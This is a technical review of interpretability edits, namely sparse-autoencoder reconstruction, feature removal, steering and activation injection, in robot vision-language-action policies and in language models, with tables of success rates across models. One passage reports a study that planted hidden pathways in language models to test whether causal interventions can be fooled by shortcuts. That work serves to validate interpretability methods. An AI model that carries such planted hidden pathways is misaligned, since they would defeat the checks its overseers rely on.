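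Residual write-back preserves what distinguishes each position from the others. With it, success rates rose from 0% to 73% for the policy OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% for GR00T N1.5 and from 3% to 100% for X-VLA, each in a single test condition. Grant and colleagues have no such result for π0.5.

Pooling did less harm in the late layers of π0.5's backbone. Success was 0% when the pooled reconstruction went into any of layers 0 to 12, but 60 to 85% at layers 14 to 17. Grant and colleagues think this is because the late activations vary little between positions. Another possible explanation is that π0.5's action expert reads the backbone layer by layer. Jin and colleagues point out that an edit near the end of the backbone therefore reaches only a few of the expert's layers.

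Grant and colleagues ran the same comparison on four other policies, all of which produce continuous actions:

| Policy | Normalized error, per-token SAE | Success, unedited | Per-token | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 0.018 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.072 | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 0.008 | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 0.002 | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
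| GR00T N1.5 (action network) | 0.010 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Reconstruction error is a poor predictor of which policy's success rate will fall more. X-VLA's per-token error was one-ninth of OpenVLA-OFT's, yet X-VLA's success rate fell by 45 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 15.

The pooled figures for X-VLA and GR00T are averages under plain replacement. They need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the 3% and 2% that the same method gave in the single conditions above.

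Grant and colleagues tried a third type of SAE, trained with an extra penalty for differences between the features at neighbouring time steps. For GR00T, its error was slightly lower than the ordinary per-token SAE's (0.008 against 0.010), but success was also lower (76% against 80%). For X-VLA, the error was only 0.015, but success fell to 24%. The penalty made the features almost identical from one step to the next. The reconstructions probably lost information about which phase of the movement the robot was in. That information accounts for little of the variance, but the policy needs it to time actions such as letting go of a cup.

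### Two different results for π0.5

Jin and colleagues found almost no drop in success rate when π0.5's action expert ran on per-token reconstructions, but Grant and colleagues found a drop of nearly 9 percentage points. The March version of Grant and colleagues' paper reported a drop of only 2 points, from 96% to 94%.

Reconstruction quality, measured by variance, doesn't explain the difference. Unexplained variance averages 1.6% over the four expert layers that Jin and colleagues tested, and Grant and colleagues' average error is 1.8%.

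The number of active features may explain more of it. Both teams used 64, but Jin and colleagues fixed only the average, so their SAE could use more features at difficult positions and fewer at easy ones. Grant and colleagues allowed exactly 64 at every position. They also tested other limits at two layers, with 240 runs for each. With 32 features, success was 45%, about half the unedited rate. With 128, it was 85%, nearly the same as without the edit. A fixed limit of 64 therefore seems to be near the point where success starts to fall.

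Reconstruction was also easier for the SAEs of Jin and colleagues, because each one covered a single suite of ten tasks. Grant and colleagues apparently trained one SAE per layer for all four suites, judging by their total of 72 for π0.5. They also averaged their results over all 18 expert layers. On the Object suite, success ranged from 55% to 100% depending on the layer, though with only 20 runs at each, so the four layers Jin and colleagues tested could easily have missed the worst ones.

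Part of the gap may come from the step limit rather than the SAEs. Grant and colleagues stop every episode after 300 steps, so an edit that only slows the robot down can count as a failure on a long task.

### Do discrete actions explain the collapse?

Both teams blame OpenVLA's use of discrete bins to represent actions. A small error in the activations can make the policy choose a different bin, and that error then affects its choice of the remaining bins for the same action. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which change only slightly when the activations change slightly.

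The best evidence for this comes from OpenVLA-OFT, which uses the same 7-billion-parameter language model as OpenVLA but outputs continuous numbers. Grant and colleagues first ran the original OpenVLA on sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions of its activations. The reconstructions explained 87 to 96% of the variance, but the success rate was 0% at every layer except the last, much as Jin and colleagues found. With OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate reached 99.2% in one test and averaged 80.1% over all layers and suites.

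When Grant and colleagues showed the two models the same images, the models' mean activations in layers 1 to 15 also pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.999). So the difference in how well the two tolerate reconstruction probably arises mainly in the later layers and the final step that produces an action.

But besides dropping OpenVLA's bins, OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions in one pass, without using its earlier outputs as input during that pass. Over 100 steps it makes 13 such predictions, compared with OpenVLA's 700 choices of bin. It therefore has fewer chances to act on its own mistakes, which might make it more robust even if it still used bins.

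The bins are also too narrow for the simplest version of the explanation, in which a small error pushes an action across a bin boundary. If 256 bins divide the range evenly, moving to the next bin changes a movement by 0.4% of its range, which would hardly affect the robot's motion. To bring the arm to a halt, the reconstruction must have made the policy choose bins far from the right ones, which is a large error in the action. This can happen because the policy scores the bins like words in a vocabulary, so the bin with the second-highest score need not be next to the one with the highest.

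Producing continuous actions is not enough to make a policy robust to reconstruction. X-VLA produces its actions by flow matching, as π0.5 does, but per-token reconstructions still cut its success almost in half. π0.5 may be more robust partly because it has two parts, and a reconstruction in one part does not replace the other's activations at the same layer.

### One bad action or many small ones?

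The fall in OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 0% is not enough on its own to show that errors compounded. Jin and colleagues interpret it that way, writing that the shifts in bins can compound over the steps of an episode.

If none of 400 independent runs succeeds, the true success rate is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Suppose an episode takes 100 steps, every step has the same independent chance λ of a fatal error, and the unedited policy would succeed 68% of the time. Then

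$$0.68\,(1-\lambda)^{100} \le 0.0075 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \ge 4.4\%$$

With seven bins per action, that is a fatal error in 0.6% of the bins chosen. A result of 0% could therefore come from either an edited policy that chooses 99.4% of bins without a fatal error and fails because episodes are long, or one that gets the first action wrong in every run.

The stall makes the second possibility a serious one. If the arm never leaves its starting position, every image the policy sees is the opening image, which is also in the log, so the policy meets no unfamiliar states and errors don't build up. A researcher could then have predicted the failure by comparing the two policies' actions on the first recorded frame. The gap would be between activation fidelity and action fidelity, not between single actions and whole episodes. If the arm instead moves sensibly for 40 steps and then freezes above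 the table, errors may well have built up. Jin and colleagues do not report when the stalls begin.

The pattern across layers suggests large errors in single actions. When the policy ran on reconstructed activations, its success rate was near zero for the three earlier layers and 34.8% for the last. Jin and colleagues attribute this difference to the last layer leaving the least room for the rest of the network to amplify an error. That amplification happens within a single step, before the robot moves.

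For π0.5 there is better evidence that damage accumulates with length. In the tests by Grant and colleagues, per-token reconstructions cost 3 to 10 points on the three shorter suites and 16 points on LIBERO-10:

| Suite | Unedited | Per-token reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Object | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Goal | 93.2% | 83.1% |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.0% | 70.3% |

By a rough calculation, a small, constant risk of failure at each step would produce about this result. Grant and colleagues give average episode lengths for GR00T of 108 steps on Goal, 136 on Object and 303 on the long suite, LIBERO-10. If π0.5's episodes have similar relative lengths, the losses on Goal imply a success rate of 62% on LIBERO-10, and the losses on Object imply 74%. The measured rate is 70.3%. The longer tasks are also harder in other ways, though, so the match is suggestive at best. A constant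 risk would also mean that errors add up over longer episodes without each one making the next more likely.

Errors could make further errors more likely if they put the robot in states that the SAE reconstructs badly. Grant and colleagues trained the SAEs in this comparison only on successful runs, so the training data contained few activations from after a serious mistake. An SAE trained on X-VLA's LIBERO activations explained 99% of the variance on LIBERO but 34% in a different simulated environment, where it did no better at the middle layers than predicting the mean.

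Measuring action agreement on recorded states, with the reconstruction in place, would settle most of this question. Jin and colleagues and Grant and colleagues report the variance explained and the success rate, but not action agreement or any other measure in between. The measures that Swann and colleagues define for their SAE features use only recorded activations, so they do not measure action agreement either.

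A close substitute exists for another policy, MolmoAct2. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the activations for the images, the instruction and the robot's state with reconstructions, and measures how much the log-probability of the recorded actions changes. Let e be the reconstruction error and g the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activation. For small errors the change is about e · g, and its average square over N recorded examples is

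$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e \cdot g_n)^2 = e\,\hat F\,e^{\top}, \qquad \hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n^{\top} g_n$$

where e and g are row vectors. An error in a direction that the actions ignore costs nothing, however large it is. When the researchers trained their reconstructions with this weighting, the variance explained went down and the recorded actions' probabilities changed less.

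Measuring action agreement on a log would not show how fast errors build up once the robot is moving. A researcher could test that by running the unedited OpenVLA for the first half of a task and then switching the reconstruction on. Jin and colleagues already use timed windows like this when they remove single features. If the arm froze at once, the problem would be in single actions, whereas compounding errors would better explain an arm that kept going for a while and gradually went off course.

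## What happens when features are removed, scaled or swapped in a running policy?

Running a policy on reconstructions tests a whole SAE at once. To learn what a single feature does, a researcher has to change that feature and leave everything else alone. The scaling edit described earlier does this. In its general form, Jin and colleagues compute

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Dec}(z') - \mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

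where z′ is the feature list z with the chosen entries changed, and Dec is the half of the SAE that turns features back into an activation. Substitution would pass on Dec(z′) alone and so also delete e = h − Dec(z), the part that the SAE fails to capture. In OpenVLA's last layer, that loss by itself halves the success rate, which would make the effect of one feature hard to see.

Keeping e can make a deleted feature look unimportant, because the policy can still get the same information from e or another feature.

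### Which features matter?

An SAE has thousands of features, and testing each one takes many runs, so Jin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which ones to test. For *event-aligned* ranking, they reduced the gripper's path to a few waypoints and grouped similar waypoints from different runs into events, such as a grasp or a release. A feature scores highly if its activity spikes, rises or falls within five steps of an event. *Window-mean* ranking uses a feature's average activity near events, and *task-mean* ranking uses its average over the whole task. As a baseline, they chose at random from the features that were active at least once.

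They then set one feature at a time to zero for the whole episode. The table shows the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Where | Unedited | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
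| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing was a much better guide to its importance than its average activity. Event-aligned ranking picked almost entirely different features from the other two rankings, and three of its top five caused nearly all the performance loss when removed. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature made the policy fail, so the choice of ranking hardly mattered. Removing a random feature there usually had little effect, but at one layer, one of the three lowered performance by 25 points while the other two had almost no effect.

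The backbone's features matter despite its small losses. When Jin and colleagues removed 16 random active features at once from its first layer, success fell from 98% to 8% on the Goal suite and by 16 to 46 points on the other suites. The backbone probably holds the same information in several features, so removing any one of them has little effect.

A feature that is active at an event in one task isn't necessarily specific to that task. Removing features from OpenVLA lowered performance by 17.8 points on the tasks used to select them and by 17.3 points on other tasks. Many of these features are probably used for movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

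Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the model. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action network, at least 40% of removals lowered performance by 50 points or more.

Researchers can also rank features by their link to failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies features that are weakly active in successful runs but strongly active around a type of failure it calls state hallucination. That pattern alone can't show whether a feature causes the failure or responds to it.

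### Would any change of the same size do as much damage?

Jin and colleagues reduced a selected SAE feature to 60% of its strength, then moved the activation the same distance in other directions for comparison. In the last layer of π0.5's action expert, weakening the feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. Moving the activation in a direction from a random set lowered success to 89%, so almost half of the damage might come from disturbing the activation, regardless of direction. Moving it along a principal component, a direction in which activations vary a lot, lowered success to 79.5%. Weakening the SAE feature was therefore only slightly more damaging than moving the activation in a direction that can be found without an SAE.

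In OpenVLA, none of these changes had a measurable effect, including weakening the SAE feature. The test therefore can't show whether the 19.2-point loss from removing features completely, which is a larger change, was specific to those features.

### Timing and duration

In another test of that layer, Jin and colleagues removed a top-ranked feature for only part of the episode. They ran 12 tasks, each from 15 starting positions from which the unedited policy had succeeded.

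| When the feature was removed | Success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the expected finish | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| An earlier 30 steps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| Whole episode | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

The 16.7% average combines two tasks where removing the feature for the whole episode did no harm with ten where it caused every run to fail. On one long task, success stayed at 100% after either 30-step removal but fell to zero when the feature was removed for the whole episode. Damage may have built up over the episode, or the task may depend on the feature at a moment outside both 30-step windows.

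The random feature's 91.7% is hard to interpret because π0.5 starts each action from random numbers and might not succeed every time even without an edit. Rerunning the unedited policy from the same positions would show how often it fails on its own.

In GR00T, removing features did the most damage at the start of the episode. Grant and colleagues found that removing them only in the early part lowered performance by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5). Removing them only in the middle or only at the end lowered it by about 14 points. An early mistake can spoil more of the remaining steps, as in the earlier calculation. It also leaves the most time to recover, but GR00T evidently recovered little.

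### How strong does an edit have to be?

As Jin and colleagues varied α, the factor that multiplies a feature, success in π0.5's action expert switched between near zero and normal over a narrow range. They also scaled one feature while the robot put a bowl on a stove, and measured how high it lifted the bowl:

| α | Change in highest lift | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
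| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (no edit) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

Halving the feature made almost no difference, but removing it stopped the robot from completing the task. If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, removal would have lowered the lift by only about 1 cm. This may be because a slightly weaker grip still holds the bowl, while a much weaker one drops it. The effects of small edits therefore poorly predict those of large ones, and removing a feature completely provides little evidence of how much of it the policy needs.

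The effect of steering can also increase more gradually with its strength. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) steers a navigation policy towards reasoning before it acts. At strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the policy reasoned 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% of the time, compared with at most 3% for a random vector. In over 40 real-world trials, the policy succeeded 37.2% of the time without steering and 74.4% with it. But the steering began only after an operator had seen the policy fail, so some of the gain may come from having a second chance.

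### Different motion at the same success rate

Jin and colleagues found two other features that changed the lift much more. Multiplying them by 1.5 made the policy lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another, and all 50 runs succeeded. These two features stood out among the six tested per task, so their effect sizes may be somewhat inflated. One of the two came from the random sample.

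The success rate would not change here, but an extra 7 cm could knock the bowl into a shelf. Removing an event-aligned feature also changed OpenVLA's motion. In runs that succeeded both with and without the edit, the gripper's path shifted by an average of 4.5 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for a random feature. An edit meant to leave behaviour alone can therefore pass a test of task success and still alter how the robot moves.

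The feature in the table should not be read as a command to lift. When Jin and colleagues gave the robot an unrelated instruction, the unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs. Amplifying the feature made the robot lift the bowl 4.1 cm less on average.

Results on a real robot arm were also mixed. Jin and colleagues told the robot to approach either red or yellow chips and scaled features in π0.5's action expert. They kept the scaling within a limited range because strong edits can cause large, dangerous movements. In the last layer, stronger suppression left the gripper farther from the chips named in the instruction. Effects in earlier layers were noisier, and Jin and colleagues could not reliably control which colour the robot approached.

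They also tried a method from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025). The method finds directions in the model's feed-forward blocks that correspond to words. Häon and colleagues had used it to change how fast and which way robots moved, including a physical arm. When they tried it with directions for "red" and "yellow", the results overlapped with those for random vectors.

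### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues replaced far more than single features. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then ran the policy on task B and overwrote its activations at each step t with the recorded ones:

$$H_t^{B,\ell} \leftarrow H_t^{A,\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the layer. In π0.5 they did this in the last two layers of the action expert, at all 50 positions in the action chunk. To measure the *override rate*, they checked whether the direction of the robot's actions was closer to task A's or task B's. The main figures leave out near-ties.

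| Model | Success at task B | Override rate | Override rate with near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (from gripper velocity) |

Injection almost always stopped the robot from doing task B, but it made the robot do task A much less reliably. In π0.5, a random direction of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5%, near the 50% expected by chance, so the figures for SmolVLA and GR00T are weak evidence of redirection. However, SmolVLA's average combines 78.6% for injection into the action expert with 25.6% for injection into the vision-language model.

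Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies contain "coordinate-bound motor programs", which send the arm to fixed places whatever the scene looks like. For π0.5, the experiment is weaker evidence for this than 99.6% suggests. Only the final output step comes after the overwritten layers, so injection is close to playing back task A's recorded actions. With the same starting noise, the actions match exactly. With different noise, the action comes out as

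$$x_{\text{final}} = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

where a_A is the recorded action and ε_A and ε_B are the starting noise in the two runs. The policy normally removes its starting noise, but it can't do so when its activations are fixed. The simulated runs did not match the noise. In two checks the resulting errors were 2.18 and 3.73, while the action itself had a size of only 1.03.

The override rate also depends only weakly on the order of the recorded steps. When Grant and colleagues shuffled them in one test, the rate fell only from 100% to 87%. An arm can evidently score highly by moving in roughly the right direction, without carrying out the steps of task A in order.

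Experiments on a physical UR10e arm reused the recorded noise. When the arm was instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl, injecting a block-stacking run made it stack blocks instead in all 26 trials. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight the arm failed to grasp the toy. Without injection, the arm never did the task it had not been given. With a random direction injected, it did so in one of 48 trials.

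They then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the object's old position, as if replaying a recording. Without injection, the policy reached the object in its new place, so the test does not show that the policy normally ignores where things are. A benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite provides better evidence for that, since moving objects cut the unedited π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. Swann and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on small datasets strengthens features tied to specific training episodes.

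Another experiment by Grant and colleagues gives better evidence about causes, because the policy still had to work out the movements itself. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction, computed from runs with the real instruction, to an early layer of π0.5's backbone. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with another task's direction. The added direction therefore conveys the goal, at least in scenes where the policy already knows the task and there is no competing instruction.

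### Zeroing whole layers

Grant and colleagues also set the output of entire layers to zero. Zeroing any single layer of X-VLA, or any one of the 16 layers in GR00T's action network, reduced success to 0%. Success also fell to about 0% for each of the five OpenVLA-OFT layers tested, but those tests used an empty instruction, which by itself lowers success on some suites. π0.5 still worked when its later layers were zeroed.

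SmolVLA seemed much more robust than the other models, but it also received a milder edit. Zeroing one layer of its action expert lowered average success only from 74.8% to 71.0% on the Goal suite, and from 41.2% to 19.2% on LIBERO-10. A layer normally adds its result to the residual stream, a running total from all earlier layers. Zeroing deleted this whole total in the other models, but in SmolVLA it deleted only what one feed-forward block added. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model depends more on any one layer.

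### Cause or mere disturbance?

If success falls after an edit, the policy may have needed the missing information, or the edit may have pushed the policy into unfamiliar states, where it could fail even if the deleted feature was irrelevant to the task.

Editing can also produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Satchel Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, r), gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model does not normally use.

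The activations injected into π0.5 were unusual in this sense. At one layer, only 0.4% of them fell within the range that covered 95% of natural ones. Random directions moved the policy at least as far from normal without producing task A's movements, so unusual activations alone can't explain the override. They could still explain much of the drop in success, since random directions in the same layers cut the success rate from 95% to 30% on the Goal suite and from 92% to zero on the Object suite.

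An edit can produce natural-looking activations without working properly. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and ran 1.4 million edits. On a task about gendered pronouns, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than edits that worked properly. A better test was to force later units back into their normal range and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This usually exposed the planted pathways, but it became unreliable when every unit in a pathway stayed within its normal range.

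Such shortcuts, in which a successful edit depends on unusual activity in later units, may be rare in some models and common in others. They accounted for at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B for one kind of edit on a grammar task.

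## What happens when an edited language model must continue from its own output?

A language model is in a closed loop even without a robot arm or a web browser, because it continues from its own tokens. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that the model can't change a token it has already written, so it can only add a correction later in the text.

When a language model only generates text, no environment responds to its output. After a robot drops a cup, the next camera image shows the cup on the floor, but if a model writes the wrong date for a meeting, nothing in its later input contradicts that date unless the prompt already contained the right one.

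### Edited facts in ordinary question answering

Some of the best evidence on this loop comes from model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. The usual test repeats the question used for the edit and measures, under teacher forcing, the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this test with ordinary question answering, where the model gets instructions along with the question and writes until it stops by itself, and a second language model judges the answer.

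The experiments covered six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. FT-M fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEND trains a separate network to predict the right weight change. ROME and MEMIT find and alter the weights that seem to store a fact. GRACE and WISE add memory to the model for the new facts. The questions came from two standard editing benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact, and from QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions taken from ordinary question-answering datasets. The QAEdit experiments used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly.

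The usual test gave average scores of about 96% on all three datasets. In realistic question answering, Llama-2-7b-chat scored 38.5% on QAEdit. Across all models, the realistic scores averaged 38.9% on QAEdit, 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact. Scores also fell sharply on the older benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the drop. GRACE did worst, falling from at least 98% to below 4% on every model and dataset.

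### How much of the gap comes from teacher forcing?

The two tests differ in the prompt, whether they use teacher forcing, how they score answers and where they cut the answer off. Yang and colleagues varied these separately for Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table shows their results averaged over the five methods that work with this model. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

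| Test | Question alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97.1% | 80.5% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 93.1% | 61.3% |
| A language model judges the answer | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Model writes until it stops by itself | 29.8% | 34.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, removing teacher forcing accounts for 4 of the 67 points lost. The full change from the usual test to the realistic one lowers the score by 63 points. Adding instructions accounts for 17 of these, removing teacher forcing for 19, the judge for 7 and letting the model finish for 20. Removing teacher forcing therefore accounts for between 6% and 31% of the gap, depending on the prompt. The effect also varies between methods. With instructions in the prompt, it lowered ROME's score from 93% to 85% and GRACE's from 41% to 4%.

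Teacher forcing inflates these scores only because the usual test gives credit for partly correct answers. The models in these experiments always chose their most likely token. If a model ranks every token of the answer first under teacher forcing, it would also generate the whole answer on its own, because the preceding text would be the same at each position. This is why FT-M, which scored 100% with teacher forcing when the prompt had no instructions, also scored 100% without teacher forcing.

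Suppose the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" but the edited model would have written "Stanford University". Teacher forcing supplies "Massachusetts", and almost any model can then predict the remaining three words. If each word is one token, the model scores 75% even though it would have answered incorrectly on its own.

The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides what the model writes next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave April 1st as the date on which April Fools' Day ends at noon, but went on to write that April 1st ended at noon on April 2nd. These are also closed-loop failures, because the model is continuing from its own correct answer. But an unedited model may also ramble after a short answer, and the experiments don't show how much of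 this the edits caused.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another. The average score fell to 9.3% on the realistic test and to about 42% on the usual teacher-forced test, so the usual test would have revealed much of this damage. It would have missed the damage to models edited with FT-M, which averaged 95% on the usual test and 40.5% on the realistic one.

### Later work on the evaluation

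In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) also tested edited models with free generation. They made a long series of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their own method, GLIME, and with an earlier one, AlphaEdit. GLIME scored 93.7% and AlphaEdit 91.2% under teacher forcing, but they scored 83.0% and 60.4% when the model wrote freely. A few very poor methods scored slightly higher in free generation (one rose from 2.6% to 7.4%), so the two tests probably also differ in what they count as a match.

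A teacher-forced score can be nearly as high when a model doesn't know the answer as when it does. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the questions researchers use to check that an edit has left other facts unchanged. On 2,000 of these questions, an unedited Llama 3 model ranked 40.6% of the answer tokens first when it knew the fact and 37.6% when it didn't.

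Giving credit only for complete answers would remove this inflation, but it is far too strict. The model ranked every token of the expected answer first for only 0.5% of the facts it knew, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, such as "MIT" instead of the full name. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's output distribution at the end of the question before and after the edit. This comparison needs no answer key, but it checks only one step.

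Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, also found large gaps between the tests. AlphaEdit scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0% without it. But they doubt that using a language model as a judge solves the problem. The correct answers are usually shorter than five tokens, while the outputs can run to 512, and they argue that judging so much extra text introduces bias.

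They also found that a model could write the new answer to an open question but choose the old one in a multiple-choice question. An agent might therefore state an edited fact correctly and then act on the original one.

This can even happen within a single reply. In an example from *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a model gives the edited fact, retracts it and answers from its original knowledge. An edit meant to change behaviour can fail because the model is able to correct itself.

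### Replacing every feed-forward block

Model editing changes a few facts, whereas circuit tracing makes a much larger edit. Its aim is to find which features lead a model to choose its next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a language model's feed-forward blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later one:

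$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of the features that take x^ℓ as input, and ŷ^ℓ replaces the block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

The result is a *global replacement model*, which can run on any text. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the easiest tokens, so the match on ordinary text is probably better.

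Covariate shift affects the replacement model even before it generates any text. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, its own outputs at earlier layers change the activations it receives at later ones. Errors can therefore compound from layer to layer within a single step.

Over many tokens, the replacement model would almost certainly write something different from the original. Suppose one token in five is as hard as those in the test, where the replacement matches the original half the time, and it always matches on the other four. The chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly is then 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The new text might still be sensible, but the next-token score doesn't measure that.

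Reconstructing a block's output more accurately doesn't always bring the edited model's predictions closer to the original's. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in a feed-forward block, about 50 at a time, and trained a simple linear correction for the block's output. In Gemma 3 4B, this method reconstructed the output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's next-token distribution closer to the original's (measured by KL divergence). Adding further terms improved the reconstruction without lowering the KL divergence.

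### Why a perfect copy of one prompt can't go its own way

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They run the original model on the prompt and store the transcoder's error at each position i and layer ℓ:

$$e_i^{\ell} = y_i^{\ell} - \hat{y}_i^{\ell}$$

The local model adds these errors back. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes, it also reuses the original's normalization factors and attention patterns (how much each position draws on earlier ones). Its activations and output then match the original's exactly, however bad the transcoder is, because the stored errors correct everything the transcoder gets wrong.

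The stored values cover only the prompt. A researcher could have the original model write another 20 tokens and store their values too. If the local model then always chose its most likely token, it would write the same 20 tokens. But if it wrote a different token, because it sampled at random or the researcher had removed a feature, the stored values from that position on would come from a different text.

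Reusing stored errors after the text has changed can make the output less accurate. Suppose that at some position one number in a feed-forward block's output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, so the stored error is 3. After a different token, the correct number might be 4 and the transcoder might give 5. Adding the stored 3 gives 8, which is off by 4 instead of 1.

The stored attention patterns cause a similar problem. Suppose a story mentions Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, and the original model later writes "Aunt" and attends to "Sally" to get the name. If the local model writes "Uncle" instead, the stored pattern still makes it attend to "Sally".

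Running the original model on the new text would provide the right values, but the local model would then match the original again no matter what the transcoder did, so we would learn nothing about how well the transcoder works by itself.

Even on the original prompt, an exact match doesn't guarantee that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8, normalized squared error of about 0.4). The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

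### Substitutions in language-model agents

Apparently no one has published a test in which a language model writes long texts or acts as an agent while SAE or transcoder reconstructions replace its activations. The closest case is probably OpenVLA, a robot policy built on a language model. It failed almost every task when reconstructions replaced the activations of any tested layer except the last.

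Researchers normally test substitutions on fixed text, as in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026). *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports explained variance and a replacement score of about 0.8 for its cross-layer transcoders. The replacement score measures the share of influence on a model's output that passes through the transcoder's features rather than coming from the stored errors, so it doesn't test whether the transcoder would work without those errors.

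One result from image generation is more encouraging. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 feed-forward blocks of an image generator with transcoders, without stored errors. The generator refines each image in four steps, each starting from the result of the last, so this is a short closed loop. On 512 prompts, the edited generator produced qualitatively the same images as the original. However, errors have little time to grow in four steps, and small differences in an image may matter less than a wrong word in a command.

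Researchers have tested steering more often in free-running text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that steering with well-chosen SAE features performed nearly as well as the benchmark's fine-tuning reference. But steering leaves most of the original activation in place, so good results don't show that the model could run on the SAE's reconstructions.

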